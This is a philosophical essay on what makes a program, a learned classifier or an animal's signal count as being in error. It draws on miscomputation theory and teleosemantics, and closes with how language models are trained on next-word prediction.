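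Software engineers usually judge a program against a specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. The encyclopedia's example is a phone app that blocks nuisance calls, which is a classifier that programmers write by hand. Customers want fewer calls from call centres, so the specification requires the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, and block calls from any number on it. The computer scientist Raymond Turner says that a text becomes a specification when somebody gives it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. The same text could instead serve as a model, which describes the artefact. If the text and the app disagree, engineers correct the app if the text is a specification and the text if it is a model. Someone who has only the text therefore can't tell which to correct.

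Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classified the ways conventional programs go wrong and argued that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one of them. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) summarise the classes in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, and the call blocker can illustrate them. A mistake is a conceptual error, such as contradictory requirements. The call blocker would have this error if it were required to block every listed number and always connect the customer's bank, but the bank's number was on the list. A failure is a material error, such as an algorithm that omits the regular updates its specification calls for. A slip is an error in the code itself, such as a mistyped variable name, and programming tools catch most slips. An operational malfunction is a hardware breakdown while the program is running.

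A stranger who didn't know what anyone wanted could still find the contradiction about the bank, but couldn't tell which requirement to drop. In other cases, whether the app has failed at all depends on what people want. Suppose a call centre rings from a new number and the app connects the call, following its specification exactly. This counts as a failure only if the specification was incomplete, and it was incomplete only because customers wanted something it left out.

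### Why copies of a program may be unable to malfunction

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue that one copy of a program cannot be worse than other copies in the way that a worn screwdriver can be worse than others of the same make. They say an item dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car. An item misfunctions if it does its job but has a harmful side effect that normal items of its type lack, as a camera does if it takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand.

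All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so none can do worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who wants to multiply two numbers but writes *x + y* by accident. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. They compare each copy with the function it actually contains, which is addition, and find nothing wrong with it. The error belongs to the programmer. (A test on 2 and 2 would not have exposed it, since both functions give 4.)

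Floridi and colleagues also discuss a real case from the online game EVE Online. In *About the boot.ini issue* (2007), Thorsteinsson, who directed the game's software group, reported that an upgrade released that December was deleting a Windows startup file, and that some computers then failed to start. According to Floridi and colleagues, no copy of the upgrade misfunctioned, because there was no normal copy to compare the harmful ones with. They allow that a whole type of program can misfunction, but only by comparison with another program, actual or possible, that meets the same requirements without the side effect.

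If ten thousand people run the email filter and every copy blocks the shop newsletter, then on this view no copy is malfunctioning. Blocking the newsletter may still be wrong, but the fault would be in the design. A design is judged against its specification, which depends on what somebody wanted. The thesis that software cannot malfunction therefore makes designers' intentions more important, because we can't judge a copy of a program as we judge a screwdriver, by comparing good copies with bad ones.

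Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, goes further and argues that not even a hardware fault makes a machine compute wrongly. His example is a logic gate, a tiny circuit that turns two input voltages into one output. It adds the voltages and produces a high output if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a high input is 5 volts, a low one is 0 and the threshold is 7. The output is then high only when both inputs are, which makes the circuit an AND gate. If wear lowers the threshold to 3 volts, a single high input is enough, and the circuit becomes an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned, but says that it still computes correctly, because the only rule it can follow is the one built into its current physical structure.

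This is the zero-error column again, since the right output is defined as whatever the structure produces. Dewhurst chooses that standard because the gate has no access to its designer's plans. But he still calls the worn gate a malfunctioning component, and Kripke's question applies to that judgement. Wear changed the threshold, and only a standard from outside the gate makes the change a fault. Dewhurst mentions that Tucker, another philosopher of computing, explicitly includes such standards in the account. Tucker separates what a mechanism does from what it is supposed to do and counts a mismatch as miscomputation. What it is supposed to do depends on its designer's intentions or its history of selection.

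de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, attack the argument of Floridi and colleagues from the side of engineering practice. They say it presupposes that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does, and that a program is a self-contained unit. Neither is true of current software. Programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people's work comes between writing a program and running it. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. In a summary with the same title, de Haas (2025) adds that questions about what failed, and who could have foreseen it, generally have no single clear answer.

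The objection to complete control is the weaker of the two, because a design error that nobody could have found is still a design error. The objection to self-containedness bears directly on classifiers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose two chips keep three significant figures, and a filter blocks a message if 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 is above zero. One chip works from left to right, rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, ends with 0 and delivers the message. The other adds the two small numbers first, rounds 100.8 to 101, ends with 1 and blocks it. Both chips work as their makers specified and run identical copies of the filter. Buda and colleagues complain that de Haas and Houkes mostly shift blame from one group of engineers to another, in the EVE Online case to those at Microsoft who let a game delete a startup file, but neither side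 doubts that the players' computers should have started.

### Errors in a program that nobody wrote

A learned classifier raises a further difficulty because no programmer wrote the rule it follows. Buda and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into a training sample, a training engine (the procedure that adjusts the coefficients) and the resulting learned model. The engine is ordinary software with a specification. They argue that the model has no functional specification of its own, because its behavior emerged from running the engine on the sample. They conclude that one should always assess a model together with its training.

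A stricter view is that a trained network cannot be correct or incorrect, because only programs that implement a specification can be. Engineers shape a network mainly by choosing its data, and the result does not implement anything, so they can test only its validity, by experiment. But an experimenter who counts successes still needs to know which answers are right, and replacing the word "correct" with "valid" does not settle that.

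Buda and colleagues keep the idea of error and distinguish several kinds. Errors of design lie in the training sample or the engine. Some are inconsistencies, such as pairing a loss that takes the logarithm of a probability with an output stage that can return 3. The other category would then have a probability of −2, which has no real logarithm. Others are omissions, such as forgetting to set how many examples the engine processes before each adjustment. An error of prediction is a mismatch between the model's output and the true value. An error of justification is a correct output reached for the wrong reason.

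They then add two kinds of miscomputation that depend on the people around the system. An implementation miscomputation occurs when some part of the system badly implements the designer's intentions. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or knows. When they asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon characters with wooden spoons. An email filter would commit an instruction miscomputation if it blocked the newsletter after the recipient had marked the shop as welcome.

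| Kind of error | Where it lies | What makes it an error | Does the definition refer to anyone's intentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Training sample or engine | Inconsistent or incomplete data or settings | Not openly, but "incomplete" invites the question "for what?" |
| Prediction | Learned model | Output differs from the true value | No |
| Justification | Learned model | Right output, reached through an undesirable correlation | Only through "undesirable" |
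| Implementation | Any part below the designer | Designer's intentions badly carried out | Yes, the designer's |
| Instruction | Output | Conflict with the user's request or information | Yes, the user's |

Buda and colleagues define implementation miscomputation using real-world ground truth to represent the designer's intentions about accuracy, even though prediction errors seem the least likely to depend on anyone's purposes. The same true values therefore serve as both facts and a proxy for what the designer wanted. The middle position from the start of the dispute can explain this. The designer decides that category 1 means "male", and after that, whether a person is male is a matter of fact.

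Whether a classifier's answer is an error can depend on whether it is judged against the training sample or the world. When the face-recognition system labels a man with feminine features as a woman, its answer fits the sample but is wrong about the man. Labelling him male would be correct, but nothing in the sample would support that answer, and Buda and colleagues say that this too can count as a miscomputation.

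They call prediction errors inevitable, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all classification methods perform equally well on new inputs when averaged over every possible dataset. In the ten-message table, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in a column of right answers, and half of those columns have a 1 for any given message. Any filter therefore makes an average of five errors per column. This average shows that no filter is better than another unless there is some reason to care about some columns more than others. It does not show that a given classifier must err at a given task, since the email filter made no errors when judged by the bulk-mail column.

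Buda and colleagues' wider theory counts an artefact as correct only when everyone's requests and ways of using it agree. The recipient wants the newsletter and the employer doesn't, so neither blocking nor delivering it would be fully correct. Unforeseen uses, such as Tatsuo Horiuchi's pictures drawn with Excel's line and fill tools, count as miscomputations only if the specification explicitly forbids them. By that rule, the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000, a password-stealing script sent as an email attachment, was not a miscomputation when it first spread, because nobody had yet ruled out such a use.

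### A flipped bit in the email filter

A file of weights is a long string of bits, and a memory fault can change one of them. Suppose the email filter looks at two features of a message. *B* is 1 if the sender addressed it to many people, and *U* is 1 if it has an unsubscribe link, which only the shop and theatre newsletters (messages 5 and 6) do. The filter blocks a message when

$$B + 0.75\,U - 0.5 > 0.$$

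The newsletters score 1.25, the other bulk messages 0.5 and the individually addressed ones −0.5, so the filter's outputs match the original table. If a fault flips the sign bit of the weight 0.75, the weight becomes −0.75. The newsletters then score 1 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the filter delivers them. Its other eight outputs stay the same.

| Standard | Delivering message 5 after the flip | Wrong outputs before | Wrong outputs after |
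|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's view of "unwanted" | Right | 4 | 2 |
| Employer's view of "unwanted" | Wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Bulk mail | Wrong | 0 | 2 |
| The file as training left it | Wrong | 0 | 2 |
| The file as it now stands | Right | 0 | 0 |

The recipient calls the old output wrong and the new one right. In Turing's terms, an error of functioning has removed two errors of conclusion, if category 1 means what the recipient takes it to mean. Floridi and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a scratched disc corrupts one instruction, and lean towards blaming the hardware rather than the software. Dewhurst would say that the filter now correctly computes a different function. For Buda and colleagues, two prediction errors are gone, but the training does not support the new answers, so these answers are arguably errors of justification.

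A stranger could discover the flip by comparing the file with the training records or by running the same training again, without knowing what anyone thinks about newsletters. This would be harder if the bit had flipped halfway through training and later adjustments had built on it, since the final file would then be what that run produced. Either way, the comparison would show only that two files differ. Engineers often alter weights on purpose, such as by rounding them to save memory, and they don't call the result corrupt. If the operator noticed the improvement and decided to keep the altered file, there would soon be little reason to call it corrupt either.

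The flip differs from deliberate rounding because memory is supposed to keep the bits that a program wrote to it. This fits a proposal by Duncan, reported in the encyclopedia, that a program serves as the specification for the machine that runs it, so a machine that departs from the program malfunctions. The standard for what counts as a fault then comes from the people who make and buy memory chips, who want the bits to stay unchanged whatever they encode. That standard does not depend on what the filter's operator wants, and it has no bearing on whether the newsletter should reach the recipient.

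## The frog that snaps at pellets: error fixed by evolution or by learning

Philosophers could always trace the standard of correctness for the coin acceptor and the adding machine to what somebody wanted. Frogs have no designer or operator, yet a frog that swallows a lead pellet seems to have made a mistake. If it really has, and if this doesn't depend on what an observer cares about, then errors can exist without a designer. A learned classifier might then make such errors too.

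### How every mistake turns into a correct answer

A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes in front of it. In the wild such things are often insects, so the frog gets fed. It also snaps at a lead pellet tossed past it, because its eyes send its brain the same signal as they would for a fly. That signal was wrong if it means "fly", but if it means "something small, dark and moving", it was right and any error came later, when the rest of the brain triggered the tongue.

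Asking what causes the signal does not settle which of these it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* starts from what it terms the crude causal theory, on which a signal represents whatever causes it. This theory leaves no room for error:

1. Flies cause the frog's signal, so the signal represents flies.
2. A pellet also causes it, so it represents pellets too.
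3. The signal therefore means "fly or pellet", and it is right about the pellet.
4. The same reasoning applies to anything else that sets the signal off, so the signal is never wrong.

An error would be something that causes the signal but that the signal doesn't represent. If the signal represents everything that causes it, the frog can't make an error. This is the disjunction problem, and the frog gets a perfect score for the same reason that the email filter got one in the bulk-mail column.

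Jerry Fodor made the problem famous in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a thought that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. A causal theory has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head. The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. If a friend's story about his childhood dog reminds a woman of her cat, a crude causal theory implies that her thoughts about cats are partly about talk of dogs.

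One fix is to count only what causes the signal in good conditions, but this requires saying which conditions are good without assuming what the signal means. The same difficulty arose with a calculator's ideal conditions. A group of theories called teleosemantics tries to identify the good conditions using biological functions. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, these theories aim to show how a physical system's internal states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact".

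### Functions that nobody assigned

Most of these theories take a part's function from its history. Karen Neander, one of their main defenders, proposed in 1991 that an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Past pineal glands did this by secreting the hormone melatonin, so a man's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to secrete any. On this account, the damaged gland fails to do what it is supposed to do, regardless of any user's wishes.

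"Supposed to" has a weaker meaning here than it usually does. Defenders of these theories say that a gland's malfunction is a descriptive fact about the gland and its ancestry, and doesn't imply that anybody ought to repair it. A trait can also lose its function. The ancestors of penguins flew, but penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection when assigning functions.

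Nanay objects that this approach is circular, because one cannot say what makes today's heart the same type of thing as past hearts without already knowing its function. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg reply that one should first trace the line of inheritance leading to a particular heart, then divide it wherever selection for pumping began or ended. The heart has the function of pumping if it belongs to a stretch in which selection favoured pumping. A malformed heart passes this test because it has the right ancestors. An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg belong to different stretches of the same line. The reply seems to remove the circularity, although the divisions may be hard to find in practice.

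Someone who knew nothing about anyone's purposes could in principle discover all of this. Evolution is therefore the best available model of a standard without a designer, provided that it determines whether snapping at the pellet is an error.

### What the tongue needs and what the eye responds to

Millikan explains what a signal represents by looking at what happens after it is sent. As Artiga presents her theory in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, a producer makes the signal and a consumer responds to it. Selection has given the consumer some function. The signal represents whatever state of the world we have to mention in the least detailed adequate explanation of how past consumers of that type managed to perform that function.

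When a beaver notices danger, for example, it splashes the water with its tail, and the other beavers take cover. Taking cover helped past beavers only when danger was near, so the splash means danger. David Papineau developed a similar theory at about the same time. In *Teleosemantics*, he applies it to monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake, because those are the predators that each response helps a monkey survive.

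A signal can have such a meaning even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a colony's beavers splash 100 times in a season and a predator is near only 10 of those times. An unnecessary dive wastes a little time, while a missed warning can be fatal, so selection may still favour the habit. If it does, then on Millikan's theory the splash means danger, 90 of the 100 splashes are false alarms, and this 90 per cent error rate is a fact about beavers.

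The consumer of the frog's signal is the system that controls prey-catching, whose function is to feed the frog. That system succeeded in the past only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal means "frog food there". The signal is correct when any nutritious insect triggers it, fly or not, and wrong when a pellet does.

Some critics think this method assigns implausible meanings. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that red things cause. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Selection favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red thing. If someone plants a red flag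 in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will walk into the crowd, and by Millikan's standard the brain state has misled them. Pietroski thinks that they have correctly seen something red and may know nothing about snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence, pointing out that a tortoise can think there is food in front of it even though nutritional value isn't visible.

Neander's own theory supports Pietroski because it bases a signal's meaning on the system that produces it. A visual system can respond only to features that affect it. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not. Past frogs' eyes were never sensitive to nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured them for that sensitivity. It favoured eyes that responded to small, dark, moving things, because such things were good to eat often enough. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and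 moving", which is true of the pellet.

The light that bounces off a fly also causes the signal, so one might ask why the signal doesn't represent the light. Neander answers that the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to whatever reflects it, and not the other way round.

Frogs can still make mistakes on this view. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Its signal is then wrong because it is responding to something that is not small. On Neander's theory, errors mostly occur when an animal is damaged or sees in unusual conditions, so many of them resemble Turing's errors of functioning. On Millikan's theory, a healthy frog in good light can also be wrong, just as a program can run correctly and still draw a false conclusion.

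### Whether evolution favours one answer

Fodor argued that evolution cannot decide between such answers. Suppose that in some pond all flies are small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving is a fly. A frog that catches flies and a frog that catches small dark moving things eat the same meals there, so selection cannot favor one over the other. But if someone throws a pellet and the frog snaps at it, the frog has made an error only under the first description. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor makes the point in terms of logic. A man may want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet the thief, even if the mayor is the thief. Similarly, a mechanism "selected for catching flies" is not necessarily selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even where these are the same things.

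The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. In Dennett's example, the heart was selected because it pumps, not because it thumps, even though the two always go together. Lawrence Shapiro, in *Darwin and Disjunction*, adds that a state can count as the solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions. Catching small dark things solves a frog's problem only in so far as those things are food.

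This reply works for pumping and thumping, but the frog's case is harder because it mattered both that the prey was small and dark and that it was food. The frog's eye responded to something small and dark, its tongue caught it, and the catch was nutritious. Without any one of these, the frog would have gone hungry. Neander gives a similar example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The change improves oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope climb higher, reach better pasture and stay healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so any of them can be called its function without getting the history wrong.

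Millikan and Neander could agree on every event in the evolution of frogs and still disagree about whether snapping at a pellet is an error. Millikan takes the signal's meaning from a late step in the causal process, when the frog gets food, while Neander takes it from an early step, when the frog detects something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar uses both, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving food". Neander defends her choice as useful to vision scientists, who explain how an animal detects an object's visible features before it detects anything else about the object. That is a good reason for vision scientists to prefer it, but it depends on what the explanation is for, and someone who studied feeding might reasonably choose differently.

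Dennett concludes that there is no deeper fact about what an animal's signal means. Fish and many other animals have brain circuits that respond to patterns with vertical symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had suggested that, before people put up buildings, almost the only things that looked symmetrical were other animals facing the viewer. The circuit's signal might therefore mean "vertical symmetry" or "someone is looking at you". A response to a symmetrical object that isn't an animal is a false alarm only on the second reading. Dennett prefers the second reading because it explains why such circuits are so common, but he denies that anything beyond this kind of explanation makes it correct. Papineau also accepts that what a signal means is indeterminate in animals that lack separate beliefs and desires, though he does not say the same of people.

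Fodor wanted to explain error without mentioning functions. If a man mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse", he does so only because horses already make him say "horse". Horses would have this effect on him even if cows never did. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and says the word means the cause on which the others depend. In the frog's case, if frogs stopped responding to small dark moving things, they would stop responding to flies. But if all flies turned white and frogs ignored them, frogs would still snap at dark pellets. The response to flies depends on the response to small dark things, so by this test snapping at a pellet is not a mistake.

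Dennett objects that the test does not show that "horse" means horse instead of "horse or similar-looking animal". Fodor's theory also applies only to "intact" perceivers, presumably those whose eyes and brains work properly, so it may need the idea of function after all.

| Theory | What the frog's signal means | Healthy frog snaps at a pellet | Brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
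| Crude causal theory | Whatever sets it off | Right | Right |
| Millikan | Frog food | Wrong | Wrong |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Right | Wrong |
| Fodor's test, as applied above | Something small, dark and moving | Right | Wrong, if "intact" excludes such damage |
| Dennett | Whatever the best explanation of its use supports | No deeper fact | Wrong on either main reading |

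The frog is therefore a better model for some errors than for others. All these views except the crude theory count the snap at the hand as a mistake, and none of them depends on what anyone wants the frog to do. They differ on the pellet, where a healthy frog meets something that its history never required it to distinguish from food. The blocked newsletter is more like the pellet than the hand, because the email filter is undamaged and working normally.

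Extending Millikan's theory to the filter would also make its errors depend on what people want. The consumer of the filter's output includes the recipient who reads whatever gets through, so what the consumer needs depends on what the recipient wants. Neander's approach would avoid this because it considers only which features shaped the filter. But under that approach, blocking the newsletter would probably count as correct, because the filter responds to features that newsletters share with other bulk mail.

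Detectors that are wrong in the same way every time raise a further problem. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing in the world is really coloured, in which case all our experiences of colour would be wrong. She argues that theories such as Millikan's and Fodor's cannot easily allow for this, because they take the meaning of a state from the things it has been connected with. On these theories, a state that has always occurred with the wrong thing would come to mean that thing. A classifier reliably repeats many of its mistakes, so a theory of its errors would have to avoid this result.

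### A frog with no ancestors

Theories that base functions on history imply that two physically identical creatures can differ in whether they make mistakes. In the best-known test of this, from 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, talks like Davidson and behaves as if he recognises Davidson's friends. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on these theories no part of him has a function. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, his random origin means that he has no meaningful states on the theories of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander. On these theories, a frog formed the same way would not be mistaken if it snapped at a pellet or at its own leg.

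Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to these theories. Many people find it hard to believe that he has no beliefs, especially if he is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that impression is already about something.

Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard throws together a copy of his old Toyota Tercel. The copy is exact, except that the pointer on what looks like the fuel gauge doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Dretske thinks it would be wrong, though tempting, to say that the gauge is broken, because nobody and nothing designed this object to measure fuel. If we can learn to resist the temptation with the car, we may be able to resist it with Swampman.

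Millikan and Neander answer that intuitions about imaginary creatures are the wrong kind of evidence. People once identified water by its look and taste, and would have called any similar liquid "water". But water turned out to be H₂O, so a similar liquid with a different composition would not have been water. In the same way, scientists may find that representation depends on history, whatever people would say about a man from a swamp. This reply depends on evidence that historical theories explain real animals better than their rivals do, and the dispute about the pellet weakens that evidence.

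Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining function without reference to history. Nanay proposes that a heart's function is to pump because pumping would help the animal now, whatever its ancestors did. Hundertmark argues that such theories face a dilemma. If what "would help" depends on the animal's actual body and surroundings, an animal in bad enough conditions loses its functions, and its signals lose their meaning just when they are likely to go wrong. If it depends on what would happen in standard conditions, someone has to say which conditions are standard, and the most plausible answer refers to past selection or design.

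Swampman is a weaker objection for a classifier than for a person. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to the email filter's weights. An office that installed it would still complain about blocked newsletters. The historical theorist can accept those complaints, since the office now uses the file as a filter, but deny that the file got anything wrong before anyone installed it. Few people would find that incredible, because hardly anyone is already convinced that a file of numbers has beliefs.

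### How learning could give a state its own job

Dretske thought that an animal's own learning, and not only its ancestry, could give its internal states a function. His account begins with indication, a relation that cannot be false. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if, in the prevailing circumstances,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1,$$

so that *R* never occurs without *C*, and this is no coincidence. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it. If people start making the buttons out of nuts and squirrels press them, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor. It does not indicate one falsely, because it has stopped indicating visitors at all.

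Error becomes possible when something has the function of indicating. A doorbell is supposed to indicate that someone is pressing the button, so it fails when a short circuit rings it. Dretske calls this an assigned function. People gave it to the bell, and if they had wanted something else from it, the ringing might have meant something else. The same is true of the coin acceptor's state Q. But a natural function would not depend on anyone's purposes or interpretations.

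Dretske considered marine bacteria that cannot tolerate much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north, guiding them down to sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lure them up to their deaths. The magnets seem to have misled the bacteria about where it was safe to go, but one can also say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Millikan objects that the bacteria need to avoid oxygen and have no use for magnetism itself, so on her theory this was an error. Wilkin thinks this solves the problem. Dretske wanted a solution that did not depend on what the organism needs, so he looked for it in learning.

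The philosopher Stephen Stich summarises Dretske's basic idea. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs whenever a certain tone sounds, but at first doesn't affect its behaviour. Pressing a lever then delivers food, but only just after the tone. Rewards gradually strengthen the connection between the state and pressing the lever, until the state causes the rat to press it. The state has this effect because it indicated the tone, so on Dretske's view it has acquired the function of indicating the tone, without anyone having to decide what it meant. If something else sets it off later, the rat has made an error.

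Dretske also used learning to address the bacteria's problem. The bacteria have only one way to detect oxygen-free water, so one can always say that their magnets indicate the nearer sign, the magnetic field, rather than the water. But an animal that can learn new signs might recognise a predator first by its shape, later by its smell and later still by the sound of its feet. Dretske argued that the animal's internal state could not then represent a fixed list of signs, since the list keeps growing while the predator stays the same. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the animal dies. Dretske could answer that the animal might have learned more signs if it had lived longer, but Loewer was unsure that this would work.

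*Learning and Selection* (2008) finds that some kinds of learning are processes of selection but many are not. A theory that explains functions by selection can therefore cover only some of what animals learn.

Dennett asked Dretske about the survival robot in correspondence, and quotes his reply that we "could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it at the moment of creation. When the robot leaves the workshop, its states have only the functions that engineers assigned to them, however well the engineers foresaw what it would meet. After it has learned from its surroundings for some time, some of its states probably have natural functions, so a learning machine could make mistakes by a standard of its own.

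### Whether anyone can say when learning ends

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can be wrong, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. Suppose the rat hears the tone 200 times, and then a door hinge squeaks at the same pitch and sets off the same state. If learning ended with the 200th tone, the state is wrong about the squeak. If learning is still going on, the state is coming to mean "tone or squeak", and there is no error.

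The boundary between childhood and adulthood is vague, but there are still children and adults. Vagueness is a more serious problem for Dretske's boundary at the end of the learning period, because that boundary determines whether an event counts as an error or as part of what the state means. An animal that learns throughout its life may never reach the period in which errors are possible. Fodor's objection therefore succeeds against Dretske's account of animals, unless Dretske can explain why some occurrences during learning were already wrong.

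The objection has less force against many machines. If engineers stop adjusting a classifier's coefficients before they put it to use, learning ends at a definite moment, which an outsider could find in the training records. That moment would be a fact about the machine, whatever the engineers' reasons for choosing it.

But knowing the date would not settle what the state means. During the first 200 tones, a squeak at the right pitch would also have set the state off. It is unclear whether the state then indicated the tone, because squeaks were absent from the circumstances that mattered, or indicated "tone or squeak" all along, although no squeak happened to occur. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. A defender could say that only things that occurred and led to food can give the state its function,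 and that squeaks never did. But the tone's pitch led to food just as the tone did, and the squeak has the same pitch. The frog's fly raises the same problem, with millions of years of evolution in place of 200 trials.

Fodor also objected that Dretske's account leaves out unlearned states. Dretske accepted this and doubted that innate beliefs or concepts exist. The newly hatched cuckoo is evidence against this view, because it rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it could have learned anything, and it seems able to make a mistake about what is an egg. Dretske later dropped the requirement of learning for representation in general and kept it only for the kind of meaning that explains behaviour.

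### Whether a learned function is still derived

Dennett objects that learning does not free an animal's states from earlier purposes. The meaning of a learned state may not depend on our intentions, but it depends on a capacity to learn that natural selection produced for reasons of a different kind. Dennett concludes that this meaning is as derived, and as open to competing interpretations, as the meaning of the coin acceptor's state Q. He adds that if trial and error within one life can give a state a function, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do the same for innate states. He also sees no reason why a state's meaning should stay fixed. A state that means one thing may come to mean another in new surroundings, just as a wrist bone became the panda's thumb.

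The comparison with innate states is convincing, and Dretske conceded much of it when he later changed his view. The claim that learned functions are derived needs more care, because "derived" can mean two things. It can mean that a function would not exist without somebody's earlier purposes, or that those purposes determine what counts as performing it correctly. The coin acceptor's function is derived in both senses, but a learned function might be derived only in the first.

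Suppose a factory builds a cleaning robot that can learn. In one house, a sensor state that the engineers never thought about begins to occur near the dark legs of a table. The robot bumps into the legs, each bump makes it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and after a few days the state causes it to turn away. The robot can learn because its makers wanted it to, but none of them assigned this state a function. If the factory's owners now decided that they had never cared about table legs, the state would still have the same effect on the robot. A stranger could work out from the record of bumps that the state helps the robot avoid collisions. So Dennett's objection does not show that the state's function depends on what anyone intended it to mean.

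His point about competing interpretations still holds, because the bumps do not determine whether the state means "table leg", "dark upright thing" or "something solid". When the robot turns away from a dark stripe on the wallpaper, it has made a mistake if the state means "table leg" or "something solid", but not if it means "dark upright thing". Because of learning, whether the robot has made a mistake is in some cases independent of what the factory wanted, but it can still depend on which interpretation we choose.

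The robot also differs from the frog in what set the direction of its learning. Frogs needed food without anyone having arranged it, and those that caught too little died and left fewer descendants. The robot had no such need to avoid bumps. Its engineers chose to make a bump weaken the behaviour that came before it. If they had made a bump strengthen that behaviour instead, for instance to build a machine that finds furniture, the same state in the same house would have come to steer the robot towards the table.

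## Networks trained to predict words: does training set a standard of its own?

The cleaning robot's engineers decided that a bump should count against whatever the robot had just done. The engineers who train a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, similarly decide what counts as a good continuation. But the individual right answers come from whoever wrote the text, not from the engineers or an annotator. If training can give a classifier a standard that doesn't depend on what its users want, a language model seems a promising place to find one.

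### The next word as a category

A language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose categories are all the words it can output (strictly, tokens, which can also be parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that engineers give the model the beginning of an existing text and compare its probabilities with the word that actually follows. For example, the word after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" is "way". If the model gives "way" a probability of 0.6, its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Tolstoy and his translator supplied this label without having a classifier in mind.

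A text can usually continue in more than one way, so there is often no single correct next word. Suppose the training text contains "the cat sat on the" 100 times, followed by "mat" 50 times, "floor" 30 times and "sofa" 20 times. A program that always guesses "mat" is wrong half the time, and no program that sees only these five words can do better. Cross-entropy loss, however, depends on the probabilities a model gives all three words, and is lowest, at about 1.03 per example, when they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has the same best guess and is wrong just as often, but its loss is about 1.55. Training therefore favours a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and by that standard a model that prints "sofa" in a fifth of its continuations is doing well.

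During training and in tests on existing documents, the right answer is the word that comes next in the text. When the model writes new text, such as an answer to a question nobody has asked before, there is no next word to compare its output with. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and continues from there.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Engineers adjust a network's weights by a method called gradient descent. For each weight *w*, the computer works out the slope of the loss *L*, which is how fast the loss would rise if *w* rose slightly. It then moves *w* a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

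$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha \frac{dL}{dw},$$

where α sets the size of the step. Imagine a model with a single weight that chooses between two words and gives the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). When *w* is 0, the probability is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 and the slope is −0.5. If α is 1, *w* moves to 0.5, which raises the probability to 0.62 and lowers the loss to 0.47. Engineers repeat such steps for every weight in the network, over a vast number of examples.

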